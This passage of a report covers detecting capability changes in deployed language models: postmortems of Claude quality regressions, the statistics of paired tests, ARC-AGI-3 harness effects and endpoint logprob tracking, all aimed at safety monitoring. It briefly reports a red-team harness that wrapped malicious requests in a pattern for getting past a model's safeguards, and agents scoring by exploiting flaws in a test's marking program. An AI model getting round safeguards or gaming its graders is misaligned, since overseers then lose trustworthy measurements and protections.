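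### The changes that Anthropic's tests missed

Anthropic had the opposite problem in August 2025. Users complained for weeks that Claude had become worse, while the company's evaluations showed no clear decline. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

On August 5, a routing fault began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. A wrong setting on one type of chip also occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. A third fault, in a compiler, made some models drop the most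 probable next word. Engineers struggled to reproduce the compiler fault because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them to small "canary" groups first. But the company wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025, *A postmortem of three recent issues*). A coding agent that writes a broken line may see the error message, correct the line and pass the task. The pass rate then stays the same, even though the user saw the mistake. Tracking the number of attempts or tokens per task might have revealed the difference.

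Anthropic did not miss all of the changes to Claude Code in spring 2026. Before it lowered the default reasoning effort in March, its tests had shown that the new setting slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. The company judged the loss acceptable, but later called this the wrong tradeoff. A better alarm threshold would not have helped, because the engineers already knew about the drop.

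The bug that erased the model's earlier reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the company's own daily use of the product. The company shipped it on March 26, needed more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on April 10.

The third change was the length limit, which the company added to the system prompt on April 16. It allowed the model 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. The engineers found the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 only when they ran a broader set of evaluations after more complaints. They withdrew the instruction on April 20.

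### How many tasks a 3-point change requires

The company hasn't published the number of tasks in those evaluations. If the 3% is a difference of 3 percentage points, the number needed to detect it is easy to estimate. (If it is 3% of a pass rate near 50%, the difference is only 1.5 points, and the test needs four times as many tasks.)

Suppose the evaluators run one set of tasks on the old configuration and a different set on the new one. At a pass rate near 50%, each result has a variance of 0.25, so the difference between two results has a variance of 0.5. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, Miller's formula gives

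n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5/0.03² ≈ 4,360 tasks in each run.

A paired comparison uses the same tasks in both runs and looks at the change on each one. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that if the model hasn't changed, the variance of the difference per task is simply the flip rate. With the 11.5% from *WatchPoint*, the formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.115/0.03² ≈ 1,000 tasks.

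| Change to detect | Tasks per run, unpaired | Tasks per run, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,570 | about 360 |
| 3 points | about 4,360 | about 1,000 |
| 1 point | about 39,200 | about 9,000 |

By the same formula, a paired comparison on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would detect a 3-point drop only about half the time, and one on 50 tasks would detect it about one time in ten. Weeks of tests on a small suite would therefore probably show no significant drop, even if the new prompt had lowered scores by 3 points.

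Kübler and colleagues recommend a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It checks whether the flips lean in one direction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks flip after an update, 65 from pass to fail and 35 from fail to pass, so the pass rate drops by 3 points. If the update made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and 65 or more would go from pass to fail only about 0.2% of the time. An analyst who compared the two pass rates without pairing the results by task would get a z of only 1.3 and would probably approve the update.

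Kübler and colleagues tried the method on compressed versions of open models, using up to 25,282 questions. Compressing one part of a small Llama model's working memory lowered its score by 0.79 points, and the test left almost no doubt that the drop was real. They also report detecting a 0.3-point drop in a larger model, but that evidence is weaker because the drop was significant at the 5% level in only two of their three tests, with p-values of 0.025 and 0.046. Reruns of an unchanged model, on the same or different hardware and software, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the results and raised no alarm. So few results flipped probably because most of the questions were much shorter than an agent's tasks.

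A safety team would need to change two features of this method. The standard version is one-sided and tests only for losses, so it never reports a rise, however large, though Kübler and colleagues say a two-sided version is straightforward. They also advise dropping questions that rarely flip, which nearly halved one benchmark of 12,032 questions with little loss of useful evidence about compression. That saves money when the concern is damage to a model, but a probe for rising capability has to keep the questions the model always fails. It can more safely drop some of those the model always passes.

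If evaluators can't find more tasks, they can run each one more often. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, answering every question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, which is still far above 3.

The phrase "no regressions" can also mislead. If a paired test on 200 tasks shows no difference and the flip rate is 11.5%, the 95% confidence interval still runs from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 4.7. An equivalence test avoids this problem by requiring evidence that any change is smaller than a limit fixed in advance. With a limit of 3 points, it would need about 1,100 paired tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such tests, alongside comparisons between two samples of the same model.

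### Effects on a small part of the traffic

Adding tasks helps much less when a fault affects only a few requests. If a fault affects a share s of requests and lowers the pass rate on them by d points, the overall pass rate falls by s × d. Anthropic hasn't said how much worse the misrouted answers were, so this example assumes a drop of 20 points. At 0.8% of requests, the overall pass rate falls by 0.16 points. A paired test would need about 350,000 tasks to detect that, and an unpaired test about 1.5 million. At 16% of requests, the overall pass rate falls by 3.2 points, and a paired test needs only about 880 tasks. But the rate was that high for one hour, and a daily probe would most likely have run at another time.

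About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same conversation then tended to go to the same wrong server. The fault therefore affected some people badly while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted one another. On Amazon's cloud service, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a probe run there would have had almost no chance of finding it.

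The solution is to test each group of servers separately. If evaluators can send tasks directly to each group, about 100 tasks per group are enough to detect a 20-point difference. If they can only send requests through the normal routing and record where each one goes, they need more than 12,000 tasks to get 100 that reach the wrong servers, because only 0.8% of requests do.

Dilution hides gains in the same way. If a company quietly gives 1% of its customers a version of a model that scores 30 percentage points higher on a hacking probe, the average score rises by 0.3 points, which is too little to trigger any practical alarm. Yet an attacker needs only one account with the stronger version. A safety probe should therefore cover every configuration that customers can reach and apply the alarm threshold to each, rather than to the average, even though this means more tests and more chances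 of a false alarm.

A pass rate is a poor way to detect some faults. A model that is working properly almost never puts unexpected Thai characters in its answers, so a single case is strong evidence of a fault. If one answer in 1,000 contained them, a check of 3,000 answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. McAllister reports that the company has since added such a check to its release process. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who thought that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time, and was relying on evaluations instead. His criticism was reasonable for the compiler fault, because a test can check directly whether the most probable word is kept, without any statistics about coding ability.

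### Different builds and overlapping changes

A large sample does not help if the tests run on the wrong software. Even a million tasks would have missed the bug that erased Claude's reasoning if they had run on a build without it. Many Anthropic employees used an internal build of Claude Code for trying out new features. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the product displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the external build.

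The lower effort setting and the reasoning bug overlapped for almost two weeks, so some users had both. Each change affected a different set of users, and together they looked like a vague general decline. An engineer who reversed one change would still have received complaints about the other.

Overlapping changes can also offset each other. Anthropic shipped the new length limits on the same day as Opus 4.7. If the new model had raised the product's pass rate by 5 percentage points and the limits had lowered it by 3, a chart would have shown only a gain of 2. To separate the two effects, evaluators can test both the old and new models with both the old and new prompts, for a total of four runs. The hidden 3 points are a concern for safety monitoring because a customer who uses the model through the API can write a prompt without the length limits and get a more capable agent than the one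 tested in the product.

### Which remedies would reveal a gain

Anthropic found how much the length limits hurt performance through ablation, which means removing one part of a system to see what it contributes. It deleted lines from the system prompt and ran its evaluations again. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to continue the ablations.

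This method can reveal gains as well as losses. If the score rises when a line is removed, the line was suppressing an ability the model already had. Testing ten lines one at a time takes eleven runs, or 11,000 attempts if each run has 1,000 tasks. At the $2 to $3 that each of MarginLab's coding tasks would cost, the total is $22,000 to $33,000. The method also misses the effects of combinations. Anthropic says the length limits did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, and testing every pair of ten lines would take another 45 runs.

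A broader suite also brings more false alarms. With 20 independent evaluations, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The drop in April appeared on one evaluation but for two models, so chance is a less likely explanation. The company also had little reason to wait for certainty, because removing two sentences from a prompt was easy.

After the faults of 2025, Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. This seems the most useful remedy for catching an unexpected gain in capability, because nobody has to suspect a particular change beforehand. The load-balancing change of August 29 looked routine, and a rule that required tests only after important updates would probably have skipped it. In 2026 the company added that more of its staff would use the exact public build. That should help with annoying faults, but employees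 who write ordinary software are unlikely to discover that the model has become better at designing a cyberattack.

The company also announced soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence. In a soak period, a change runs under observation before it goes further, while a gradual rollout gives it to more users in steps. Both give evaluators groups with and without the change on the same days, so a busy server affects the two alike. The evaluators have to compare the groups directly, because a 3-point effect on 5% of users moves the overall average by only 0.15 points. The canary groups of 2025 were already a form of gradual rollout, and they didn't help, presumably because the measurements on them were too noisy.

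A soak period would reveal a dangerous gain only if someone ran a capability probe on the new build during that period. Anthropic's stated condition for a soak period is that a change could trade off against intelligence, so a change that everyone expects to improve the model might go straight to all users. A safety team would want a soak period for that kind of change too.

Anthropic's new evaluations from 2025 are meant to distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably. A team can check whether a test does this by deliberately changing the system, as NinjaHawk did by lowering the reasoning effort. For safety monitoring, the change should be an improvement, such as a larger token budget or a stronger model behind the same interface. If the test doesn't detect the improvement, the absence of alarms is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

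Complaints eventually exposed the faults of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. In 2026, users again noticed the decline first, and some measured it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Safety teams can't count on this kind of help, because people complain when they get worse answers but may have good reason to keep quiet if they find that a model has become better at breaking into networks. Tests of the company's own product also wouldn't show what a customer can achieve by building a better harness around the same model.

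## Gains from a new harness on an unchanged model

In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, in the standard harness and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). If evaluators had switched from the standard harness to the adapted one between two rounds of a probe, their chart would have shown a 30-point gain even though the model had not changed.

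ARC-AGI-3 comes from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests of general reasoning. In each of its games, the player sees a grid of coloured cells, with no rules or stated goal, and has to find out what the available actions do. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the number that people took, so it is not a pass rate. A score of 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

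### How the two harnesses differ

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue without losing what it has learned. ARC Prize documents both harnesses in an open-source repository but can't see the hidden reasoning, so outsiders can't tell exactly what information produced the extra 30 points.

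An earlier experiment gives a good idea of the possible gain, though. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmark's public games. The model scored 13.3% in the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see a record of its recent moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted older messages instead of dropping them, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model needed about a sixth as many output tokens.

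ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
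| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The table shows that a harness does not add a fixed number of points, so evaluators cannot subtract a constant and continue with the old chart. The gain ranges from 36 to 80 points for a single model, depending on one setting, and it also differs between models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter.

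A new harness can also change how models rank. In the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. These scores are presumably from the adapters, though the page doesn't specify the harness.

The better harness was also cheaper. At high effort, GPT-6 Astra's run cost $18,817 with the adapter and $40,705 without it. The lower cost also matters to a safety team, because an attacker with a fixed budget could make about twice as many attempts.

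### Gains from budgets, tools and programs

Memory is only one part of a harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test on a cyber range, a practice network for simulated attacks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at the highest budget. GPT-5.5 also did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which condenses long interactions. So the effect seen on ARC-AGI-3 also occurs outside puzzle games. Breaking into a network takes many steps too, and an agent that forgets which passwords it has already tried will waste most of those steps.

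The largest gain on a fixed model comes from a harness called Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In Schema, the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happened in the game, and uses the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. All three results date from July 2026.

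Some of these gains may not need a human engineer. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, in a harness called PRO-LONG, the model built its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, which seems right. They also show that a model can now improve part of its own harness during a test, so a harness with a code interpreter can change even if the testers don't change it.

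A changed harness can of course also lower a score, as Anthropic's length limits did in Claude Code.

### Why one chart cannot serve both purposes

Evaluators want to know whether the model has changed and what people can do with it today. They have to keep the harness the same to answer the first question, because otherwise they can't tell a change in the model from a change in the software around it. The second question requires the strongest harness they know of, which will change whenever someone finds a better one.

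A chart that mixes scores from different harnesses is hard to interpret. ARC Prize's results page has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, in which OpenAI's best score rises from 7.8% in July 2026, using the standard harness, to 99.95% in September, using the adapter. The September model scored 62.7% in the standard harness. So if that harness stayed the same over the summer, about 55 of the 92 points reflect a better model, and the other 37 appeared when the harness changed.

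The 99.9% score required both the new model and the adapter, so the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only half right. The new model was far better than the old one in the standard harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games with the same kind of memory.

Using only the strongest harness would not solve the problem, because its scores soon reach the top of the scale. Between September and November, the score of OpenAI's best model went from 99.9% to 100% with the adapter and from 62.7% to 70.3% in the standard harness. The adapter score could not have risen by more than 0.1 points, however much the model had improved. After the November result, the researcher Samuel Albanie wrote that "arc-agi-3 is dead" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). He has a point if the goal is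 to measure what models can do at their best. But the benchmark can still serve as a fixed probe for detecting changes in this model, because its score in the standard harness can rise by almost 30 more points.

Relying only on the standard harness is more dangerous. If a safety team had set an alarm at 80% on a test that behaved like this one, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored 70% in the standard harness and not triggered the alarm, while people using the ordinary developer interface got 100% from it.

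### The dispute over which version to test

Before ARC Prize published both scores, it defended using only the standard harness. When OpenAI announced its higher score for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standardized setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair and that a simple harness makes a model's weaknesses easier to see. It also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, relying on its own notes.

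OpenAI answered that no benchmark measures a model alone. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex run them that way, so a harness that removes the reasoning tests a product that nobody uses. The argument is strong, although OpenAI has an interest in making it because its score tripled with the change of harness. Using the same harness for everyone isn't quite neutral if one company's models depend more than another's on the feature it leaves out.

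The best argument against letting everyone use their own harness is that a harness can overfit to the test. Noqta, a technology site, describes a harness tuned to particular public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, would therefore allow "general-purpose API settings available to all API users" but not a harness built to beat the benchmark.

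Chollet's line makes sense for a leaderboard, but a safety team can't use it because an attacker may well build a harness for only one purpose, such as finding faults in one kind of server. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a custom harness that wrapped each malicious request in a reusable pattern for getting past the safeguards. A safety test should include harnesses like that, as long as they also work on targets their makers didn't tune them on.

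OpenAI's May 2026 guidance largely settles the argument by separating two kinds of claim. For a controlled comparison, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. For a claim about what a system can do, they should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, the report should call the result a lower bound. OpenAI treats avoidable under-elicitation in a capability test as a measurement failure. It also asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, so that they don't rely only on a stripped-down interface.

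A developer will readily point out that a harness was too weak on a public benchmark, where a higher score is good advertising. It has less reason to do so on a test of hacking ability, where a higher score can lead to expensive safeguards or a delayed release. An outside evaluator should therefore choose the strongest harness, or at least be free to try others besides the developer's.

ARC Prize now labels and reports results from the two harnesses separately. It had published more than one score for a model before. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores for one OpenAI model at two levels of compute, the larger using 172 times as much as the smaller.

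### Rules for running two tracks

A monitoring team can do much the same with two charts, one for a fixed harness and one for the best harness it has found.

On the fixed track, the team freezes everything it controls, including the code, prompts, tools, token budget, reasoning effort and the rule for handling long conversations. It runs the probe often and applies a control limit or CUSUM. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* recommends its harness for comparing model versions on the same games and catching regressions. Compaction and retained reasoning may run on the developer's servers, where the developer could change them without notice. A fixed harness that keeps its own notes avoids this problem but scores lower. The team could also freeze two harnesses, a simple one and one that uses the developer's features. If only the second harness's score changes, the cause may be in those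 features.

The fixed harness must not be so weak that scores are close to zero, because a model can then improve a good deal before its score rises. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness. Scores in the middle of the range have room to rise or fall.

The best-harness track needs fewer rounds of testing but more searching for better harnesses. At ARC Prize's prices, running GPT-6 Astra once in each of the two harnesses, at the effort level that scored highest, costs about $45,000 in total, so doing this every week would cost $2.3 million a year. A sensible compromise is to run the best harness at every model release, whenever the fixed track raises an alarm, and whenever a promising new harness appears. The team compares this score with a set level of concern rather than a baseline, because it needs to know whether the ability has become dangerous, whatever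 made it grow. The safety buffer has to allow for better harnesses that nobody has found yet.

When a harness on the fixed track has to change, the old baseline no longer applies. Suppose the 50-task probe has a baseline of 50% and a new harness raises the pass rate to 65%. The CUSUM from the MarginLab example would then grow by 5 tasks a round and raise an alarm in about three rounds, even though the model had not changed.

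To prevent this, the team should run both harnesses on the same model and the same days before it retires the old harness. Ten rounds of each would measure the 15-point jump with a standard error of about 3 points, or less because both harnesses use the same tasks. The new chart's upper 3-sigma limit is 43 tasks instead of 36, and a CUSUM tuned to a 10-point rise subtracts about 35 tasks a round instead of 27.5. If the old chart had been drifting upwards, the team should finish investigating that drift before it restarts the chart from zero.

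The developer should also keep the 15 points on record as a gain in what the system can do. If the level of concern is 60%, the new harness has taken an unchanged model past it, and the developer needs to respond as it would to a stronger model. Restricting the harness may not help, because anyone who has a copy can keep using it.

Rerunning older models in the new harness is also worthwhile while they are still available. When METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, added tasks to its test suite and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and re-evaluated models under the new setup so that their scores remained comparable. If the model and harness have changed at the same time, separating their effects requires testing both the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses.

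### The error from picking the best of several harnesses

The best-harness track tends to overstate the pass rate, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a team tries ten harnesses on 100 tasks each, and all ten have a true pass rate of 50%. The standard error of each score is 5 points. The largest of ten independent, normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, so the highest score will average about 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7%, even though all ten harnesses are equally good.

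The error grows with the number of harnesses and shrinks as the team adds tasks.

| Equally good harnesses tried | Average excess of the best score, 100 tasks | Average excess, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 4.7 points |

An alarm at 59 tasks out of 100 would have a false-alarm rate of 4.4% for a single harness and 36% for the best of ten. The search can also produce a false trend. If the team tries five harnesses one quarter and twenty the next, the best score will rise by about 3.5 points on average, even if the model and the quality of the harnesses stay the same.

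These figures assume the errors are independent, which is close to a worst case. Running all ten harnesses on the same 100 tasks removes part of the noise. If the flip rate is 11.5%, as in *WatchPoint*, and the harnesses are equally good at every task, the excess falls to about 3.7 points. In practice, different harnesses will suit different tasks, so the real excess is probably between 3.7 and 7.7 points.

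Usually some harnesses are truly better than others. Suppose their true pass rates are spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring of ten will then score about 59%, but its true pass rate will average only 52.4%, so about a quarter of the apparent gain is real.

A retest removes the error. The team picks the winner on the first 100 tasks, runs it on 100 fresh ones, and reports only the second score. The luck that helped the harness win does not affect the new tasks, so the second score averages 50% in the first example and 52.4% in the second. The retest adds 100 attempts to the search's 1,000. The second score still has a standard error of 5 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. Averaging the two scores would keep half of the original error, and reporting the higher one would keep all of it or add to it.

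The retest needs fresh tasks because repeating the old ones would remove only part of the luck. A harness that happened to suit the old tasks would do well on them again, like the one that scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. For the same reason, the team can't tune the harness using the retest results and then test it again on the same tasks. ARC Prize tells developers that its evaluations are not a tool for iterative development.

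ARC Prize has a check of this kind for outside submissions. It accepts a new score only if the results on public tasks and on its unpublished "semi-private" tasks differ by no more than a set limit. The limit is a strict 3 points for ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-3 it is 15 points, partly because the public and semi-private sets differ in difficulty, so an error of 8 points could easily pass.

Some of ARC Prize's own headline scores are also the best of several. The 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra is the highest score from six effort levels, each run once. The six adapter scores average 98.3%, so if effort makes little difference with the adapter, picking the highest score inflates the result by at most one or two percentage points, far less than the gap between the harnesses.

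Selection also favours harnesses that help a model cheat. If one of ten harnesses lets the agent find a flaw in the marking program, that one will probably score highest. In an example OpenAI gives, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when reviewers stopped counting successes that came from exploiting the test. Fresh tasks with the same flaw would not reveal the problem, so someone has to read what the agent did with the top-scoring harness.

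Keeping the best result can be valid when whoever makes the attempts can tell which one worked. Zeng and colleagues first ran GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower effort level, reran every game that scored below 80 at maximum effort, and kept the higher score. A player who can't see the score would not know which attempt to keep, so the result somewhat overstates what one attempt achieves. A hacker, by contrast, knows at once whether a break-in has worked. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the hacker's 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is a real ability. For such cases, OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, which would be $500 at $50 an attempt. The retest should then cover the whole procedure, with the same number of attempts on each fresh task.

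## Hourly checks on 189 model interfaces

A full capability probe is too expensive to run every hour. DailyBench tested five models four times a day for $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days. An outsider can at least use a much smaller test to check whether a model's output has changed, and so decide when a full probe is worth running.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built such a test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). An API is the interface through which other programs send requests to a model, and an endpoint is one model as served by one company. The researchers checked 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

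### One token an hour

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities, so a probability of 50% has a logprob of −0.69 and a probability of 1% has a logprob of −4.6. Some APIs return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the reply. These logprobs can reveal a small shift in the model's probabilities even when the reply stays the same.

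The researchers sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and asked for one token back. A prompt this simple works because an update usually changes all of a model's weights, which affects its response to almost any prompt. In laboratory tests, longer prompts of up to 33 tokens worked only slightly better.

Logprobs vary a little between identical requests, so a tester can't just check whether two replies are equal. The method instead compares N earlier replies with N later ones. For each token, it takes the average logprob in each group and the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic S is the mean of these differences:

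S = (1/n) × Σ |average logprob of token i earlier − average logprob of token i later|

Here n is the number of different tokens in the replies. If three tokens have averages of −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 in the earlier group and −0.3, −1.7 and −3.8 in the later one, S is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.2.

A permutation test turns S into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if nothing has changed. A computer pools all 2N replies, splits them at random into two groups of N, and calculates S again. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the original S. If the model hasn't changed, it shouldn't matter which replies came first, so the original S should look like the shuffled values. The tester declares a change if the p-value is below a level chosen in advance.

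To compare this method with two others, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models, for example by training them a little further or deleting some of their weights. The AUC in the table is the probability that a method scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Queries | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
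|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | one letter, one token back | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice test | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, 50 tokens back | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are for one endpoint at the GPT-4.1 prices the researchers used. For 189 endpoints, they come to about $26, $63,000 and $28,000 a year. Logprob tracking has only a small lead over the algebra questions, and the confidence intervals overlap, so its main advantage is its low price.

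### The 37 suspected changes

The researchers compared the latest 24 hourly replies from each live endpoint with the previous 24. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means the probability of a typical token has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The method could detect a single step of additional training in the laboratory, but the rule used on the live endpoints probably missed changes that small.

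Each group of replies covers a full day, so busy hours affect both groups equally. However, detection is delayed because new replies enter the comparison one at a time. S peaks 24 hours after a change, and a shift of 2.0 takes about 12 hours to reach the 1.0 limit. After 48 hours, both groups contain only new replies and S is back to normal. Because the baseline moves, slow drift can go undetected.

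The average rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and host, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. The closed endpoints seem to have been those of OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which made up about a quarter of the tracking time. If so, open models had about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year and closed ones about 0.3. Hosts can compress an open model's weights or change the software and hardware that run them, so open models can change more often than customers might expect from models with public weights.

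In June and July 2025, the researchers asked four companies about some of the earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers therefore had no independent record to check the alarms against. Two of the 37 alarms came from free endpoints whose paid versions showed the same change, so there were at most 35 separate events.

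### Hundreds of thousands of tests

The researchers tested 189 endpoints hourly over 120 days, but they did not track every endpoint for the whole period. Their total was 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly tests. At a false-alarm level of 0.1%, that many tests would produce about 375 false alarms, about ten times the 37 changes they reported. Even if all 37 changes were real, 91% of the alarms would be false.

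The researchers avoided this by using the two strict limits for S instead of p-values on the live data. The false-alarm rate of this rule is unknown. If S followed a normal distribution, a value 12 standard deviations above the average would practically never occur, but nobody has shown that it does. For a distribution of unknown shape, we can only be sure that such values occur in at most 1 of 145 tests, which would allow up to 2,600 false alarms. The true number is probably much closer to zero.

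A high limit was still sensible because the estimated standard deviation can easily be much too low. The researchers estimated it from the last 100 values of S, but consecutive values share almost all of their replies, so 100 values contain only about as much information as three separate comparisons.

### Three corrections on one set of p-values

Statisticians mainly use two error rates for a large set of tests. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in the set. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, where the share counts as zero when there are no alarms.

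The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used it in *You've Changed* when comparing features such as word count and emotional tone in text from five OpenAI models. They made 220 comparisons between different models, so the 5% significance level became 0.023% for each comparison.

The Holm method also limits the family-wise error rate but is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and divides the significance level by the number of tests that remain, so with eight tests it divides by 8, then 7, then 6, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its cutoff.

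The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate to a chosen level. It sorts the p-values of the m tests from smallest to largest and gives the one in position i a cutoff of i/m times that level. It then raises an alarm for the largest p-value at or below its cutoff and for all smaller ones.

The table applies all three to invented results from eight endpoints, at a level of 5%.

| Endpoint | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
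|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.0063, alarm | 0.0063, alarm | 0.0063, alarm |
| B | 0.0068 | 0.0063 | 0.0071, alarm | 0.0125, alarm |
| C | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188, alarm |
| D | 0.027 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250, alarm |
| E | 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313, alarm |
| F | 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| G | 0.47 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| H | 0.80 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

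Without a correction, six endpoints would raise an alarm. Bonferroni leaves one alarm, Holm leaves two and Benjamini-Hochberg leaves five. Endpoint D's p-value is above its Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff, but D still raises an alarm because endpoint E has a larger p-value that is below E's cutoff.

For the 375,000 hourly tests, the Bonferroni cutoff would be about one in 7.5 million. A permutation test needs at least 7.5 million shuffles to measure a p-value that small. With ten replies in each group, as in the laboratory tests, no number of shuffles would be enough, because there are only 184,756 ways to split 20 replies into two groups of ten.

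### Tests that arrive without end

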